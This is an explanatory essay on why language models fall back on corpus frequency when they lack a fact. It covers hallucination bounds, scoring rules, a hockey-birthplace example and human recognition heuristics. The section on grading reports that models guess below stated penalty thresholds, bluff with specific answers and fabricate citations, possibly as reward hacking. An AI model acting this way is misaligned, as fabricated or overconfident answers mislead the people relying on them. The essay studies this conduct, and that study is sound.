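# When guessing from corpus frequency is rational for a language model, and when it becomes systematic error

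## What it means for a language model to guess from frequency

A large language model learns to predict how text continues from a very large body of text, its training corpus. Anything it can state without looking things up comes from that corpus. The model usually answers even when asked about facts that the corpus mentions rarely or never, and its answer is often a common one, such as a famous name, a big city or a popular profession. A frequency guess is an answer the model gives because something was frequent in the corpus, not because it retrieved the fact. Such guesses can be right surprisingly often, but their errors tend to be in the same direction.

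A model asked whether Turin or Venice has more inhabitants can retrieve both populations and compare them. (Turin has more, roughly 850,000 against 250,000.) It can also choose the name that appears more often in its corpus, very probably Venice, and get the answer wrong. Or it can give the answer that usually goes with questions of this form, whichever cities they name. In a two-way choice, that may just mean naming the city listed first. If the question had been about Milan or Bergamo, retrieval and frequency would both have given Milan, and a reader could not have told from the answer which one produced it.

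*Knowing the Facts but Choosing the Shortcut* (Lehmann, Lee and colleagues, 2025) tested ten open models on questions like this about ten kinds of thing, including cities, rivers and mountains, and separately asked each model for the numbers. The models often picked the item that their own numbers ranked lower, although following the numbers would have given more correct answers. So a model can use a shortcut even when it has the facts.

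Open-ended questions have the same ambiguity. A model that completes "Astrid Lindgren was born in" with "Sweden" may have stored the author's birthplace, or may only have matched a Swedish-sounding name to a country. In *Fact Recall, Heuristics or Pure Guesswork?*, Saynova, Hagström and colleagues (2024) re-examined 1,209 correct completions from GPT-2 XL, a small model from 2019, that researchers had treated as recalled facts. They judged that 510 probably rested on such surface cues, and that 365 concerned facts too obscure for the model to have memorised. Those proportions may not hold for larger, newer models, but a correct answer from one of them still doesn't show whether the model recalled the fact or guessed it.

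### How training turns counts into expectations

During training, the model gives every possible next word a probability at each point in a text. (Strictly, the units are tokens, which are words or pieces of words.) An algorithm then adjusts the model's internal numbers so that the word that came next would have received a slightly higher probability. The penalty for each word *w* in the text is −log *q*(*w*), where *q*(*w*) is the probability the model gave it.

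Suppose that after "was born in" the corpus continues with "London" 3% of the time and "Paris" 2%, and that the model cannot yet tell one case from another. Its average penalty is −Σ *p*(*w*) log *q*(*w*), where *p*(*w*) is the share of each continuation in the corpus and *q*(*w*) is the probability the model gives it. The penalty is smallest when *q* equals *p* for every word, so the model learns these frequencies without anyone programming in a table of counts. Kalai, Nachum and colleagues (2025), in *Why Language Models Hallucinate*, describe this first stage of training as fitting a probability distribution to text, and prove that under fairly general conditions a well-fitted model will produce some errors even if its corpus contains none.

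Models also learn frequencies early in training. Michaelov, Levy and Bergen (2025), in *Language Model Behavioral Phases are Consistent Across Architecture, Training Data, and Scale*, examined more than 1,400 snapshots of models at different points in training. The models' predictions first correlated with how common each word is, then with how often it follows the preceding word, then with how often it follows longer and longer sequences. Three quantities (a word's frequency, its frequency after the preceding words, and its similarity in meaning to the context) accounted for up to 98% of the variation in the models' probabilities. However, the test sentences contained no capitalised words after the first, so they included hardly any names, and the largest model had 12 billion parameters. The result concerns ordinary prose and doesn't show how a model answers questions about particular people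 and places.

Zucchet, Bornschein and colleagues (2025), in *How do language models learn facts?*, trained small models on biographies of invented people, each with a unique name and six attributes such as birthplace and employer. No attribute could be inferred from another. In a very short first phase, the models learned how common each value was across the whole population. Their performance then plateaued at exactly the level an ideal predictor would reach using only those frequencies. The models started to connect names with attributes only after this plateau, whose length grew almost in proportion to the number of people.

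The plateau is as clean a picture as there is of a *prior*: the probabilities a model gives to possible answers before anything specific to the subject has come in. Information about the subject then shifts them. Abdallah, Ali and colleagues (2026), in *Large Language Models Systematically Favor Popular Options*, write this for multiple-choice questions as

*pᵢ* ∝ *πᵢ* · *φᵢ*

Here *pᵢ* is the probability the model gives to option *i*, *πᵢ* is a prior that rises with the option's popularity, and *φᵢ* is how strongly the model would favour the option if popularity had no effect. If *φ* is the same for every option because the model has no information on the subject, *π* alone determines *p*. If *φ* favours the right answer only weakly, a prior that rises steeply with popularity can still make a more popular wrong answer more probable. The equation describes the model's outputs and does not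 show that the network represents these two quantities separately and multiplies them.

The pattern of errors depends on how steep the prior is. Kalai and colleagues asked DeepSeek-V3 for the first author's birthday three times and got 3 July, 15 June and 1 January. The true date is in autumn. Birthdays spread fairly evenly over the year, so no date is much more likely than another, and wrong guesses scatter. Birthplaces cluster in a few large cities, so wrong birthplaces should cluster there too, which would make them systematic errors because they share a predictable direction.

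When a language model lacks a fact, its wrong answer is not always a guess from frequency. Once the models of Zucchet and colleagues had begun to learn about individuals, they no longer answered questions about people outside the training data according to how common each value was overall. They gave wrong values confidently, though less confidently than for people in the training data.

### Three counts that can disagree

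"Frequent in the corpus" can mean several things, and much confusion comes from running them together.

*Entity frequency* is how often the corpus mentions a particular person, place or thing. For most models, only the developer can count it, but a few have fully open training data. Mozafari, Piryani and Jatowt (2026), in *Pretraining Exposure Explains Popularity Judgments in Large Language Models*, counted mentions of 2,000 entities in the 7.4 trillion tokens behind the OLMo models. The counts had an average rank correlation of 0.76 with Wikipedia page views. When the larger OLMo model judged which of two entities was more popular, its rankings had a correlation of 0.80 with the counts. Both figures are inflated because the sample took the 200 most-mentioned and 200 least-mentioned entities of each type and left out the middle. The correlations fall to 0.41 and 0.51 among the most-mentioned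 entities alone, and to 0.10 and 0.31 among the least-mentioned, so corpus counts are much better for separating famous entities from obscure ones than for ranking the obscure ones.

*Answer frequency* is how often a given value fills a given relation across all entities, such as how often "France" is the country of birth. It matters most where few answers are possible. *Thinking to Recall* (2026) notes that a model asked for someone's profession can default to a common one, whereas a question whose answer is a person's name is hard to guess. An early demonstration, *Knowledgeable or Educated Guess?* (Cao, Lin and colleagues, 2021), used BERT, a model that fills in blanks. In its test set, every answer to a given relation was equally common, so any five answers covered under 8% of the questions. BERT still gave one of its five most frequent answers to 52% of them. Its accuracy was 16%, against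 30% on a standard test set where a few answers dominated. Hiding the subject's name often changed the spread of predictions only a little. BERT is far weaker than any model in current use, so the size of the effect is only of historical interest.

*Association frequency* is how often a given entity and a given word or value occur together. Kang and Choi (2023), in *Impact of Co-occurrence on Factual Knowledge of Large Language Models*, counted the documents in an open corpus that contain both a subject and a candidate answer. Tim Mitchell, who was born in Detroit, appeared with "Detroit" in 19 documents and with "London" in 246. GPT-J, which was trained on that corpus, gave his birthplace as London.

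That example is ambiguous, because London is also the usual answer to "was born in" and is mentioned often in general, so all three counts may have favored it. Kang and Choi therefore compared rankings of candidates by overall frequency, by joint occurrence with the subject, and by joint occurrence with overall frequency divided out. When the candidates were limited to answers that fit the relation, joint occurrence alone picked the right one about 60% of the time, as often as GPT-J did. A model's reliance on such an accurate cue is hard to detect, because most of the correct answers it produces look like knowledge.

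The following example, with invented figures, shows how the counts can differ. Suppose someone asks where a minor ice-hockey player was born. He comes from Moose Jaw, Saskatchewan, and spent his career in Boston.

| City | Mentions in the corpus | Times it completes "was born in" | Documents shared with the player |
|---|---|---|---|
| New York | 9,000,000 | 40,000 | 12 |
| London | 8,000,000 | 70,000 | 5 |
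| Boston | 2,000,000 | 15,000 | 310 |
| Moose Jaw | 20,000 | 300 | 4 |

Entity frequency favours New York, answer frequency favours London, and association frequency favours Boston. Each would produce a different wrong answer, so the answer a model gives can help identify the source of its error.

Hu, Tong and colleagues (2026) formalize part of this distinction in *Understanding Why Language Models Hallucinate*. They write the prior for a cue *k* together with a task *t* (roughly, the relation that the cue calls up) as *π*(*k*, *t*) = *π*(*k*) · *π*(*t* | *k*). The first factor is the cue's share of all cue occurrences in the corpus, and the second is the share of that cue's occurrences that go with *t*. A cue can therefore be rare in the corpus but occur overwhelmingly with one task, or be very common without any task dominating.

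*Tracing Multilingual Factual Knowledge Acquisition in Pretraining* (2025) reports that a model is more likely to recall a fact the more often it appears in training text. A model may therefore answer correctly about a much-discussed subject because repetition helped it learn the fact. The answer is a frequency guess only if the model would have favoured it without having learned the fact.

### Two standards for a rule of thumb

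Psychologists have argued for decades over whether people who judge by cues like these are making a mistake. In the 1970s Daniel Kahneman and Amos Tversky began a programme of experiments that compared human judgement with the rules of logic and probability. A well-known result is the conjunction fallacy, in which people rate two things together as more probable than one of them alone. Kahneman and Tversky also described the availability heuristic, which *CogBias* (2026), a study of cognitive bias in language models, explains as judging how frequent or probable something is by how easily it is retrieved or how memorable it is.

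Gerd Gigerenzer and his colleagues studied how often simple rules give the right answer in real environments. Their best-known rule, the recognition heuristic, is to guess that if you recognise only one of two objects, it is the larger. They also tested a rule called take-the-best by using it to judge which of two cities has more inhabitants. It checks cues, such as whether a city has a top-division football team, one at a time from most to least reliable, and stops at the first that separates the two cities. In *Homo Heuristicus* (2009), Gigerenzer and Brighton report that take-the-best beat multiple regression on average across 20 prediction problems, while looking up 2.4 cues where regression used 7.7. They had expected the simpler rule to be slightly less accurate. Regression fitted the data it had already seen more closely but predicted new cases less well.

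The same article complains that virtually every experiment in Kahneman and Tversky's line of research set out to show people violating some standard of rationality. This is a rival's description, but it concedes that Kahneman and Tversky's side always accepted that heuristics are sometimes good. In *Why Heuristics Work* (2008), Gigerenzer argues that neither logic, probability nor heuristics is best in every situation, and that it is useful to study which environments a given rule suits. He calls that fit ecological rationality.

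Two standards underlie the quarrel. *Moving LLM evaluation forward* (2025), an article that applies research on human judgement to testing language models, calls them *coherence* and *correspondence*, terms it takes from the psychologist Kenneth Hammond. Coherence is whether judgements are consistent with one another and with the rules of logic and probability, and correspondence is whether they match the world. A model that gives the right populations for Turin and Venice and then picks Venice as the larger city fails on both. If it swapped the two figures and picked Venice, it would be coherent but wrong. If it swapped the figures for Milan and Bergamo and still picked Milan, it would be incoherent but right. Lehmann and colleagues measure the two separately, scoring each choice against the model's own numbers and again against the true ones.

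Correspondence is the more useful standard for judging a frequency guess made in real ignorance. A model with no population figures has little information that its choice could contradict, so the remaining question is how often the choice is correct.

Whether the human research helps here depends on whether a model's fallback is the same kind of thing as the human one, and whether the conditions under which the human rules succeed also hold for models. Similar errors would not settle the first question, because different processes can easily produce the same answer. On the second, a familiar name is informative to people because newspapers and conversation reflect a city's size. For a model, the training corpus has to reflect it. *Meta-learning ecological priors from large language models explains human learning* (2025) gives some reason to think it can, since it uses language models to generate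 tasks with the statistics of everyday human environments. But a corpus that reflects public attention faithfully will still mislead about population when a city's fame is out of proportion to its size, as Venice's is. The two questions can also have different answers. A model's preference for frequent names might work nothing like human recognition and yet succeed and fail on the same pairs of cities, because its accuracy depends on how well the counts correspond to the populations, whatever mechanism turns the counts into a choice.

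## When the most frequent answer is the best guess

Training pulls a model's probabilities towards the frequencies in its corpus, but only as finely as the model can tell one case from another. Let *x* stand for the information in a question that the model can use, and *a* for a possible answer. The best prediction is then

*q*(*a* | *x*) = *p*(*a* | *x*)

where *p*(*a* | *x*) is how often *a* comes next across all the places in the corpus that look the same to the model. If the model can't tell two people apart, it has to give both the same probabilities, and the best it can do is average over their answers, weighting each person by how often the corpus mentions them. If a name tells the model nothing at all, *x* contains only the relation, and the best prediction is the spread of answers for that relation as a whole. A model that falls back on answer frequency when it knows nothing else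 is doing what its training rewards.

A model may not be able to use all the information in its prompt. Kalai and colleagues asked DeepSeek-V3 how many Ds there are in "DEEPSEEK", and it answered 2 or 3 in ten trials. The word contains one D, but models receive text in chunks such as "EEP" and "SEE", which makes letters hard to count. DeepSeek-R1, which reasons in writing before it answers, spelled the word out and counted correctly.

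When a model has partial information about a case, its best guess is the most common answer among similar cases. A Swedish surname, for example, makes Sweden a more likely birthplace, whatever the most common birthplace is overall. An unfamiliar name is also informative, because obscure people may come from different places than famous people do. The most common answer overall is the best guess only when nothing distinguishes the case from others.

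### Choosing one answer

In a hypothetical corpus, 50% of the statements about where players in an ice-hockey league were born name Canada, 30% name the United States and 20% name Sweden. A user asks a model where a player was born, and the model knows nothing about that player. The players users ask about come from the three countries in the same proportions as in the corpus.

If the model always answers "Canada", it is right half the time and scores .50. If it draws its answers at random in proportion to the shares, it scores .5² + .3² + .2² = .38, since each draw has to match the correct country. No mixture of answers scores above .50, because a model that gives answer *i* with probability *rᵢ* scores Σ *rᵢpᵢ*, a weighted average of the shares *pᵢ*, which can't exceed the largest share.

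Pretraining, the first stage of training, teaches a model to predict text and leaves it with probabilities near .5, .3 and .2, not a habit of always saying "Canada". A model that put all its probability on Canada would incur an infinite penalty the first time the text continued with "Sweden". The probabilities are turned into an answer by the software that picks the words, which can take the most probable one or draw at random, or by later training that rewards correct answers.

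Now suppose the questions come from a different source, such as a quiz about players recruited from American colleges, and the true shares are .2, .5 and .3. A model that always answers "Canada" scores .20. One that samples in the old proportions scores .5 × .2 + .3 × .5 + .2 × .3 = .31. Always answering "Canada" was the best policy under the old shares, but it now does worse than sampling because its only answer has become the least likely to be correct. A model that based its answer on the new shares would always say "United States" and score .50 again.

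So far a wrong answer has cost nothing. Suppose instead that a right answer earns 1 point, a wrong one loses λ points, and "I don't know" earns 0. An answer that is right with probability *p* has an expected score of *p* − λ(1 − *p*), which is above zero only if

*p* > λ/(1 + λ)

If a wrong answer subtracts as many points as a correct answer adds, the model should answer only when it is more than 50% likely to be right. The table shows the average score per question for a model that always answers "Canada".

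| Penalty λ | Answer only if *p* exceeds | Score if the questions match the corpus | Score if the shares have shifted |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | .50 | .20 |
| 1 | .50 | 0 | −.60 |
| 3 | .75 | −1.00 | −2.20 |
| 9 | .90 | −4.00 | −7.00 |

"Canada" is the best guess in every row where the questions match the corpus, but the model should still abstain when the penalty is 3 or 9.

A model can sometimes meet the threshold by giving a vaguer answer. In the original example, "North America" is right 80% of the time, which is high enough for a penalty of 3. The answer is worth giving if knowing the continent would help the person asking.

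### Why rare facts produce errors

*Calibrated Language Models Must Hallucinate* (Kalai and Vempala, 2023) gave an early mathematical account of why good predictors state falsehoods. It concerns arbitrary facts, such as who ate what for lunch on Tuesday, which a model can't work out from a rule. By contrast, a model can learn the rule for determining whether 572 is less than 120,523. The proof assumes that the model generates text without being asked a question and that its training corpus contains no errors.

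By Alan Turing's estimate, if 20% of the observations in a sample are things that occur in it exactly once, about 20% of future observations from the same source will be things the sample doesn't contain. A corpus in which many facts appear only once therefore probably leaves out many others.

The next step uses calibration, which here means that the model's probabilities match real frequencies: statements that it generates one time in a million should, on average, turn up in real text one time in a million. A calibrated model has to reserve some probability for facts missing from its corpus. But it can't tell those facts from the far more numerous falsehoods that look just like them, so nearly all of the reserved probability ends up on falsehoods. In their simplest version of the result, with at least 99% probability over the choice of training data,

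hallucination rate ≥ monofact rate − miscalibration − 300 × (facts ÷ possible falsehoods) − 7/√*n*

A hallucination is a plausible falsehood produced by a language model. The monofact rate is the number of facts that appear exactly once in the training documents, divided by the number of documents. When the corpus is large and a kind of fact has many false alternatives, a calibrated model should hallucinate at about the monofact rate. For example, if half of all lunch reports appear only once, the model should invent about half of the lunches it describes. Book and article titles usually appear in many places, so Kalai and Vempala saw no statistical need for models to invent them, although models were known for doing so.

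Kalai and colleagues extended this in 2025 to models that answer questions and can say "I don't know". They show that a model's error rate when generating answers is at least roughly twice its error rate on the simpler task of judging whether a given answer is valid. For arbitrary facts, this gives much the same minimum error rate as before. If 20% of the birthday facts in a corpus appear only once, a model fresh from pretraining should get at least 20% of birthdays wrong.

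Their theorem for arbitrary facts assumes that every possible answer is equally likely to be correct, which is about right for birthdays but wrong for birthplaces. In the hockey example, a blind guess of "Canada" is correct half the time, so the error rate can be much lower than for birthdays, but every remaining error gives "Canada" for a player born elsewhere. The theorem predicts how many errors to expect but not this bias, which comes from the same uneven distribution that makes the guess useful.

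In *Tracing the Scientific Discovery Capacity of LLMs to Their Training Data*, Uzunoglu, Revsine and colleagues (2026) object to a related assumption in Kalai and Vempala's proof, that all unseen statements are equally likely to be true. Under this assumption, a model has practically no chance of producing a statement that is both new and correct. They add a class of candidate statements that the data make plausible but don't settle. If candidates are true with average probability γ, weighted by how often the model produces each, the ratio of new truths to falsehoods among them is γ/(1 − γ). If "Canada" has a 50% chance of being correct, guessing it gives one right answer for each wrong one, and at 20% it gives one right answer for every four wrong ones. The team trained models to propose chemical formulas with specified properties and changes to DNA with specified effects, then counted exact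 matches with results published after the models' knowledge cutoff. Models produced more matches when their training sets contained more facts that appeared only once.

The original relationship has also held up in experiments. Miao and Kearns (2025), in *Hallucination, Monofacts, and Miscalibration*, used 10,000 statements about films to train very simple models that predict each item from the one before. The share of false statements rose roughly linearly, from about 0% to about 50%, as the monofact rate went from 0% to 100%. They then repeated as little as 5% of the training examples to make models deliberately overconfident about them. This cut hallucination by up to 40% without lowering accuracy, and the reduction was significant in six of eight configurations. The size of the effect varied widely with the model and the data, so the bound is a better guide to the direction of change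 than to the error rate of any particular system.

None of this makes falsehoods inevitable, because a model can abstain, as Kalai and colleagues stress. A program that used a calculator and a database of questions and answers, and returned "I don't know" for everything else, would never hallucinate. It would be badly calibrated as a predictor of text, because real text is full of things missing from its database, but that wouldn't matter to someone using it to look up facts.

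### Grading that rewards guessing

In the second half of their 2025 paper, Kalai and colleagues argue that models often guess when they could abstain because of how tests are scored. Most benchmarks give 1 point for a correct answer and 0 for anything else, including "I don't know". The penalty for a wrong answer is therefore λ = 0 and the confidence threshold for answering is 0, so any answer with some chance of being right has a higher expected score than abstaining. Nine of the ten popular benchmarks they examined gave no credit for admitting ignorance, and the tenth, WildBench, gave partial credit.

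The same scoring also favours the most common answer over a random one. Developers who select models by accuracy will prefer a model that scores .50 on the hockey questions to one that scores .38. The model learns the probabilities in pretraining, and accuracy grading then pushes it towards always giving the most likely answer.

*Evaluating large language models for accuracy incentivizes hallucinations* (Kalai, Nachum and colleagues, 2026), an updated version of the same work, compares two OpenAI models on SimpleQA, a test of 4,326 short factual questions. o4-mini answered almost all of them and got more than three quarters wrong. GPT-5-mini made far fewer errors because it often abstained, but its accuracy was slightly lower.

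They also tested four leading models of late 2025 (Gemini 3 Pro, GPT-5, Grok 4 and Claude Opus 4.5) on the same questions, this time stating the scoring rule in each one. The models abstained more when the penalty for errors was higher, but not enough. With penalties equivalent to 3 and 9 points, all four scored below zero, worse than if they had abstained on every question. They were answering well below the stated threshold.

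In one simple remedy, the model answered each question twice and abstained if its answers disagreed. On ordinary questions, this lowered GPT-5's accuracy from .49 to .42, which would count against it on a leaderboard. When the questions stated a penalty of 1, the remedy raised GPT-5's score from .18 to .30. Comparing answers works best when guesses vary, as they do for birthdays. If a model answers "Canada" both times because Canada is common, the remedy doesn't catch the guess.

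Arithmetic is enough to show that grading rewards guessing, but it is harder to establish that this is why models guess. *On the Fundamental Limits of LLMs at Scale* (2025) extends the argument to reward models, the programs that score a model's answers during later training. If they favour long and confident answers over accurate ones, the model will learn to produce detailed fabrications. This mechanism is plausible, but it depends largely on whether reward models do favour such answers.

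Naboulsi (2026), in *Are Fake Citations a Form of Reward Hacking?*, investigated why language models invent references. In the main analysis, twelve versions of open models, some only pretrained and some given later training, answered 900 questions on law, science and medicine. The fabrication rate was 4.8% in the versions that were only pretrained and 56.7% in the later-trained ones. Asking for citations raised fabrication by 47.8 percentage points more in the later-trained versions than in the others. A stand-in reward model given only surface features, and not whether a reference existed, scored the later-trained output higher 86% of the time, largely because that output contained more citations.

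This fits the incentive account. But Naboulsi also predicted, before collecting any data, that later training would increase fabrication most where the incentive to fabricate was greatest, and that prediction was wrong. Models that have only learned to follow instructions might also supply references whenever someone asks for them. Varying the reward during training could distinguish the two explanations, but this experiment did not vary it.

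### Five premises

The case for answering with the commonest value depends on five things:

1. The corpus mirrors the world.
2. The question comes from the same distribution as the statements in the corpus.
3. The model has no better information about the case.
4. The costs favour answering.
5. The listener can tell that the answer is a guess.

If the corpus does not mirror the world, a model's errors are biased towards whatever people write about most. The theory of hallucination mostly does not address this problem. As *Innovation* (2026) points out, Kalai and Vempala's framework counts a statement as a fact if the source of the documents can produce it. Under this definition, a model trained on Wikipedia hallucinates only when it produces something that Wikipedia doesn't contain, and a model that repeats a popular misconception from its corpus has made no error.

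*Meta-learning ecological priors from large language models explains human learning* provides some direct evidence on how well text reflects the structure of the world. Jagadish, Thalmann and colleagues had the language model Claude 2 make up learning problems, such as predicting a person's weight from the calories they eat, and fill in the numbers. Of roughly 10,000 problems with one input, about 75% were linear, 12% exponential, 7% quadratic and 6% periodic, and most of the linear ones sloped upwards. The team compared the problems with 60 real regression datasets, and a second set, about sorting things into categories, with a standard collection of real classification datasets. The invented category problems resembled the real ones in how noisy they were, how strongly their features were correlated, and how few of those features mattered.

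The researchers then trained small networks on the invented problems. The networks predicted people's choices in 15 experiments better than several established psychological models did. This suggests that a corpus can convey how quantities are usually related. It is weaker evidence that particular quantities in the corpus are accurate, such as how many hockey players come from Sweden, because the comparison concerned the structure of the problems and not the frequency of names or answers. A good match with human choices also doesn't prove that the corpus is accurate, since people and text could share the same distortions.

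Even if the corpus is accurate, the questions may have a different mix of answers. Quiz writers like surprising answers, and people tend to look up what they couldn't have guessed. Corpus frequency also reflects the number of statements rather than people, so a star whose birthplace appears in a thousand articles counts a thousand times. When the mix differs, the model's errors concentrate on the answer that was common in the corpus, and its confidence in that answer is wrong too. With a penalty of 0.5 for a wrong answer, the threshold for answering is one third, so a model that takes "Canada" to be 50% likely will answer. If the true figure is 20%, it loses 0.2 points per question on average, even though it follows the rule correctly.

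When a model has better information but doesn't use it, it gives the common answer instead of the correct one. Some models made this kind of error when they picked a city that their own population figures ranked lower. Such errors may be biased in the same direction as errors made from real ignorance, but the model could have avoided them.

If the expected harm of a wrong answer outweighs the expected benefit of a right one, a model that guesses answers when it should abstain. Its guesses are as accurate as before, but it makes too many of them. The right threshold for answering depends on the use. Kalai and colleagues give the example that inventing the meaning of an acronym does less harm than inventing the capacity of a lift. They also note that users rarely say how sure they want a model to be, so the model must infer the stakes.

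The last premise concerns the listener. Suppose a model knows the birthplaces of 80% of the players and guesses "Canada" for the rest, with half of those guesses right. Its overall accuracy is 90%. A listener who can't tell which answers are guesses will be 90% confident in every answer, which is too little for the known ones and far too much for the guesses. If this listener needs to be 75% sure before acting, they will act on every answer, including the fifth that have only a 50% chance of being right. The model would give the same answers to an attentive listener, so the extra error is in what this listener believes.

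Answering "Probably Canada, but I don't know this player" would avoid much of the harm of a wrong guess, but training models to score well on tests does little to encourage such answers. Kalai and colleagues observe that bluffs tend to be specific, such as "September 30" when "Sometime in autumn" would be more honest.

### Systematic but not irrational

Even when all five premises hold, the errors lean. Take 100 of the original hockey questions and count the correct answers under each policy.

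| True birthplace | Questions | Correct if the model always says "Canada" | Correct on average if it samples in proportion |
|---|---|---|---|
| Canada | 50 | 50 | 25 |
| United States | 30 | 0 | 9 |
| Sweden | 20 | 0 | 4 |
| Total | 100 | 50 | 38 |

The model that always says "Canada" mislabels every American and every Swede as Canadian. These errors are systematic, since anyone who knows the policy can predict each one. Yet given the same information, and one point for each correct answer, no other policy has a higher expected score.

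Sampling removes the bias toward the most frequent answer. In every hundred answers, the model on average calls 15 Canadians American and 15 Americans Canadian, 10 Canadians Swedish and 10 Swedes Canadian, and 6 Americans Swedish and 6 Swedes American. These errors have no predictable direction and cancel out in the totals, but there are 62 of them, 12 more than if the model always gave the most frequent answer.

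Whether a model's errors are systematic or scattered is therefore not enough to show whether its guesses were rational. A guess is irrational only if the model could have scored better with the information it had and the penalties it faced. For example, it might have failed to use a fact it had stored, treated a quiz question as typical of the corpus when the wording showed otherwise, or answered when the penalty for error made abstaining the better choice.

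A model that always guesses Canadian still gets the biography right for every Canadian player and wrong for every Swedish one. Someone who collected a thousand of these guesses to find out where the league's players come from would conclude that all of them are Canadian. The model that samples would get fewer individual players right, but its guesses would give very nearly the correct share of each nationality.

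## Recognition as a cue in human judgement

People who know little about a subject also guess from frequency, because they have heard of some things and not of others. Goldstein and Gigerenzer (2002), in *Models of Ecological Rationality*, asked about a dozen Americans and Germans whether San Diego or San Antonio has more inhabitants. About two thirds of the Americans correctly chose San Diego, as did all the Germans, who knew far less about American cities. All the Germans had heard of San Diego, but about half had never heard of San Antonio.

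A dozen people is a small sample, but similar results have turned up elsewhere. Gigerenzer and Goldstein report in *The recognition heuristic* (2011) that a BBC radio programme asked listeners in London and New York in 2009 whether Detroit or Milwaukee was larger. In London 82% correctly said Detroit, compared with 65% in New York. In an older study, 50 Turkish students who knew little about English football forecast 32 cup matches almost as well as 54 British students did (63% correct against 66%). In 627 of the 662 cases where a Turkish student found one team familiar and the other completely unfamiliar, the student backed the familiar one.

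Such guesses follow the recognition heuristic. Goldstein and Gigerenzer state it for any criterion (the quantity a question asks about, such as population): if you recognise only one of two objects, infer that it scores higher. (Where familiar things tend to score lower, the rule runs the other way.)

They distinguish three states of knowledge. An object may be unrecognised, meaning the person has never come across it; merely recognised, meaning they know only that they have come across it; or recognised along with other knowledge about it. The rule treats the last two alike. It gives the same answer to someone who knows only the name "Dortmund" and someone who can recite the local football results, provided the other city is new to both. The rule treats recognition as all or nothing, whereas the fluency and availability heuristics depend on how quickly or easily something comes to mind.

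A person following the rule also stops thinking once they find that they recognise only one of the two cities, so nothing else they know about that city can change their answer. Psychologists call such a rule noncompensatory because no amount of other evidence can outweigh the leading cue. Most of the argument about the recognition heuristic has been over this feature.

### How accurate the rule can be

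The recognition validity, α, measures how good a cue recognition is for a particular person and a particular set of objects. Take every pair in which the person recognises one object and not the other. If the rule gives the right answer in *R* of those pairs and the wrong answer in *W*, then

α = *R* / (*R* + *W*)

A validity of .5 means recognition is no better than a coin toss. Goldstein and Gigerenzer surveyed 20 people in Berlin and found average validities of .95 for the populations of the ten largest Indian cities, .85 for the heights of the ten highest mountains, .69 for the lengths of the ten longest rivers and .64 for the sizes of the ten largest seas.

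A person's score on a whole test also depends on how often the rule applies. Suppose the test consists of every possible pair from a set of *N* objects, of which the person recognises *n*. In some pairs they recognise one object and are right with probability α. In others they recognise neither and have to guess. In the rest they recognise both and must use whatever else they know, which gives the right answer with probability β, the knowledge validity. The expected share of correct answers is

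*f*(*n*) = 2(*n*/*N*)((*N* − *n*)/(*N* − 1))α + ((*N* − *n*)/*N*)((*N* − *n* − 1)/(*N* − 1))·½ + (*n*/*N*)((*n* − 1)/(*N* − 1))β

Goldstein and Gigerenzer illustrate the formula with three Parisian sisters who take a test on the 100 largest German cities. The youngest has heard of none of them and scores 50% by guessing. The eldest has heard of all 100 and uses what else she knows about them to pick the larger city 60% of the time. The middle sister has heard of 50. Her α is .8, and when she recognises both cities she is right as often as the eldest, so her β is .6.

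The middle sister recognises exactly one city in 2,500 of the 4,950 pairs and gets 2,000 of those right. She recognises neither city in 1,225 pairs and gets about 612 right by guessing. She recognises both in another 1,225 and gets 735 right. Overall, she gets nearly 68% right, more than the sister who knows twice as many cities.

The table shows what the formula gives for other numbers of cities, with α fixed at .8.

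| Cities recognised | Share correct if β = .6 | Share correct if β = .8 |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | .500 | .500 |
| 20 | .601 | .608 |
| 50 | .676 | .726 |
| 60 | .681 | .753 |
| 80 | .661 | .788 |
| 100 | .600 | .800 |

With β at .6, someone who has heard of only 20 of the cities does as well as someone who has heard of them all. Goldstein and Gigerenzer call this a less-is-more effect. It arises because learning a new name lets a person use recognition on some pairs that were blind guesses, but makes them rely on knowledge for other pairs where recognition used to help. When the eldest sister learned her hundredth city, she had no blind guesses left to improve, and the 99 pairs in which she had recognised one city became pairs in which she recognised both. Her expected score on those pairs fell from about 79 to about 59.

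Learning the last unfamiliar name lowers accuracy whenever α > β. When α ≤ β and knowledge is at least as good as guessing (β ≥ ½), recognising fewer names can't raise accuracy. A person who recognises every name scores β, and *f*(*n*) can't exceed β because it is an average of α, ½ and β, weighted by how common each kind of pair is.

This argument holds α and β fixed, but in real learning they change. Goldstein and Gigerenzer therefore had a computer program learn the names of 83 German cities in order of their fame among Chicago students. It also learned facts of the kind take-the-best uses to predict population. With two facts for every city, the program did worse when it recognised all 83 cities than when it recognised 23. With nine facts for every city, this effect almost vanished.

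In experiments with people, the effect has been small. Goldstein and Gigerenzer tested 52 Chicago students on the largest American cities and the largest German ones. The students averaged 71.1% on their own country and 71.4% on Germany. The gap of 0.3 points is no evidence that they did worse on American cities, though it is striking that they did no better. Pohl (2011), in *On the use of recognition in inferential decision making*, a critical survey of the debate, notes that Goldstein and Gigerenzer report no statistical test of the gap. One possible explanation for its small size is that many Americans know for certain which of their cities are the largest. Goldstein and Gigerenzer calculate that knowing just the top three in order and guessing the rest gives a score of 63%.

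In Pohl's own experiments, by contrast, accuracy rose with the number of cities participants recognised. On average they recognised 6.6 of 11 Belgian cities, 9.5 of 11 Italian ones and all 11 German ones. Pohl also calculated the largest less-is-more effect that eight of his data sets could have produced. It was zero for four of them and between 2.2 and 8.0 points for the others. The arithmetic of the three sisters example is sound, but few real sets of objects seem to have the high α and low β that the effect requires.

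The best direct evidence comes from an experiment in which Goldstein and Gigerenzer deliberately made city names familiar. Sixteen Munich residents answered questions about the populations of American cities in weekly sessions for four weeks. The last session repeated 100 questions from the first, all pairs in which the participant had originally recognised only one city. Accuracy on these questions fell from 74.8% to 71.3%, and the share of pairs in which participants chose the city they had not originally recognised rose from 9.6% to 17.2%. In other pairs, where one city had become familiar only through the experiment and the other was completely new, they chose the familiar one 74.3% of the time.

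The fall in accuracy only just reached significance, on a one-sided test with 16 people. The preference for repeated names over new ones was much clearer. Hearing a place's name in a laboratory carries no information about its population, but it still shifted people's judgements of size.

### Why a familiar name carries information

Recognition is a useful cue to a city's population only if something connects the population with the names people recognize. Goldstein and Gigerenzer call this connection a mediator. In their example, a university's endowment is often confidential, but richer universities may appear in newspapers more often, which makes readers more likely to have heard of them. A reader can then use recognition to infer something about the endowment without having seen a figure.

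To test this account, they counted the *Chicago Tribune* articles that mentioned each German city with more than 100,000 inhabitants over twelve and a half years (Berlin had 3,484) and asked 67 Chicago residents whether they had heard of each city. For American cities, they counted articles in the German weekly *Die Zeit* and used recognition tests from 30 students in Salzburg.

| Correlation between | German cities | American cities |
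|---|---|---|
| Newspaper mentions and population | .70 | .72 |
| Newspaper mentions and recognition | .79 | .86 |
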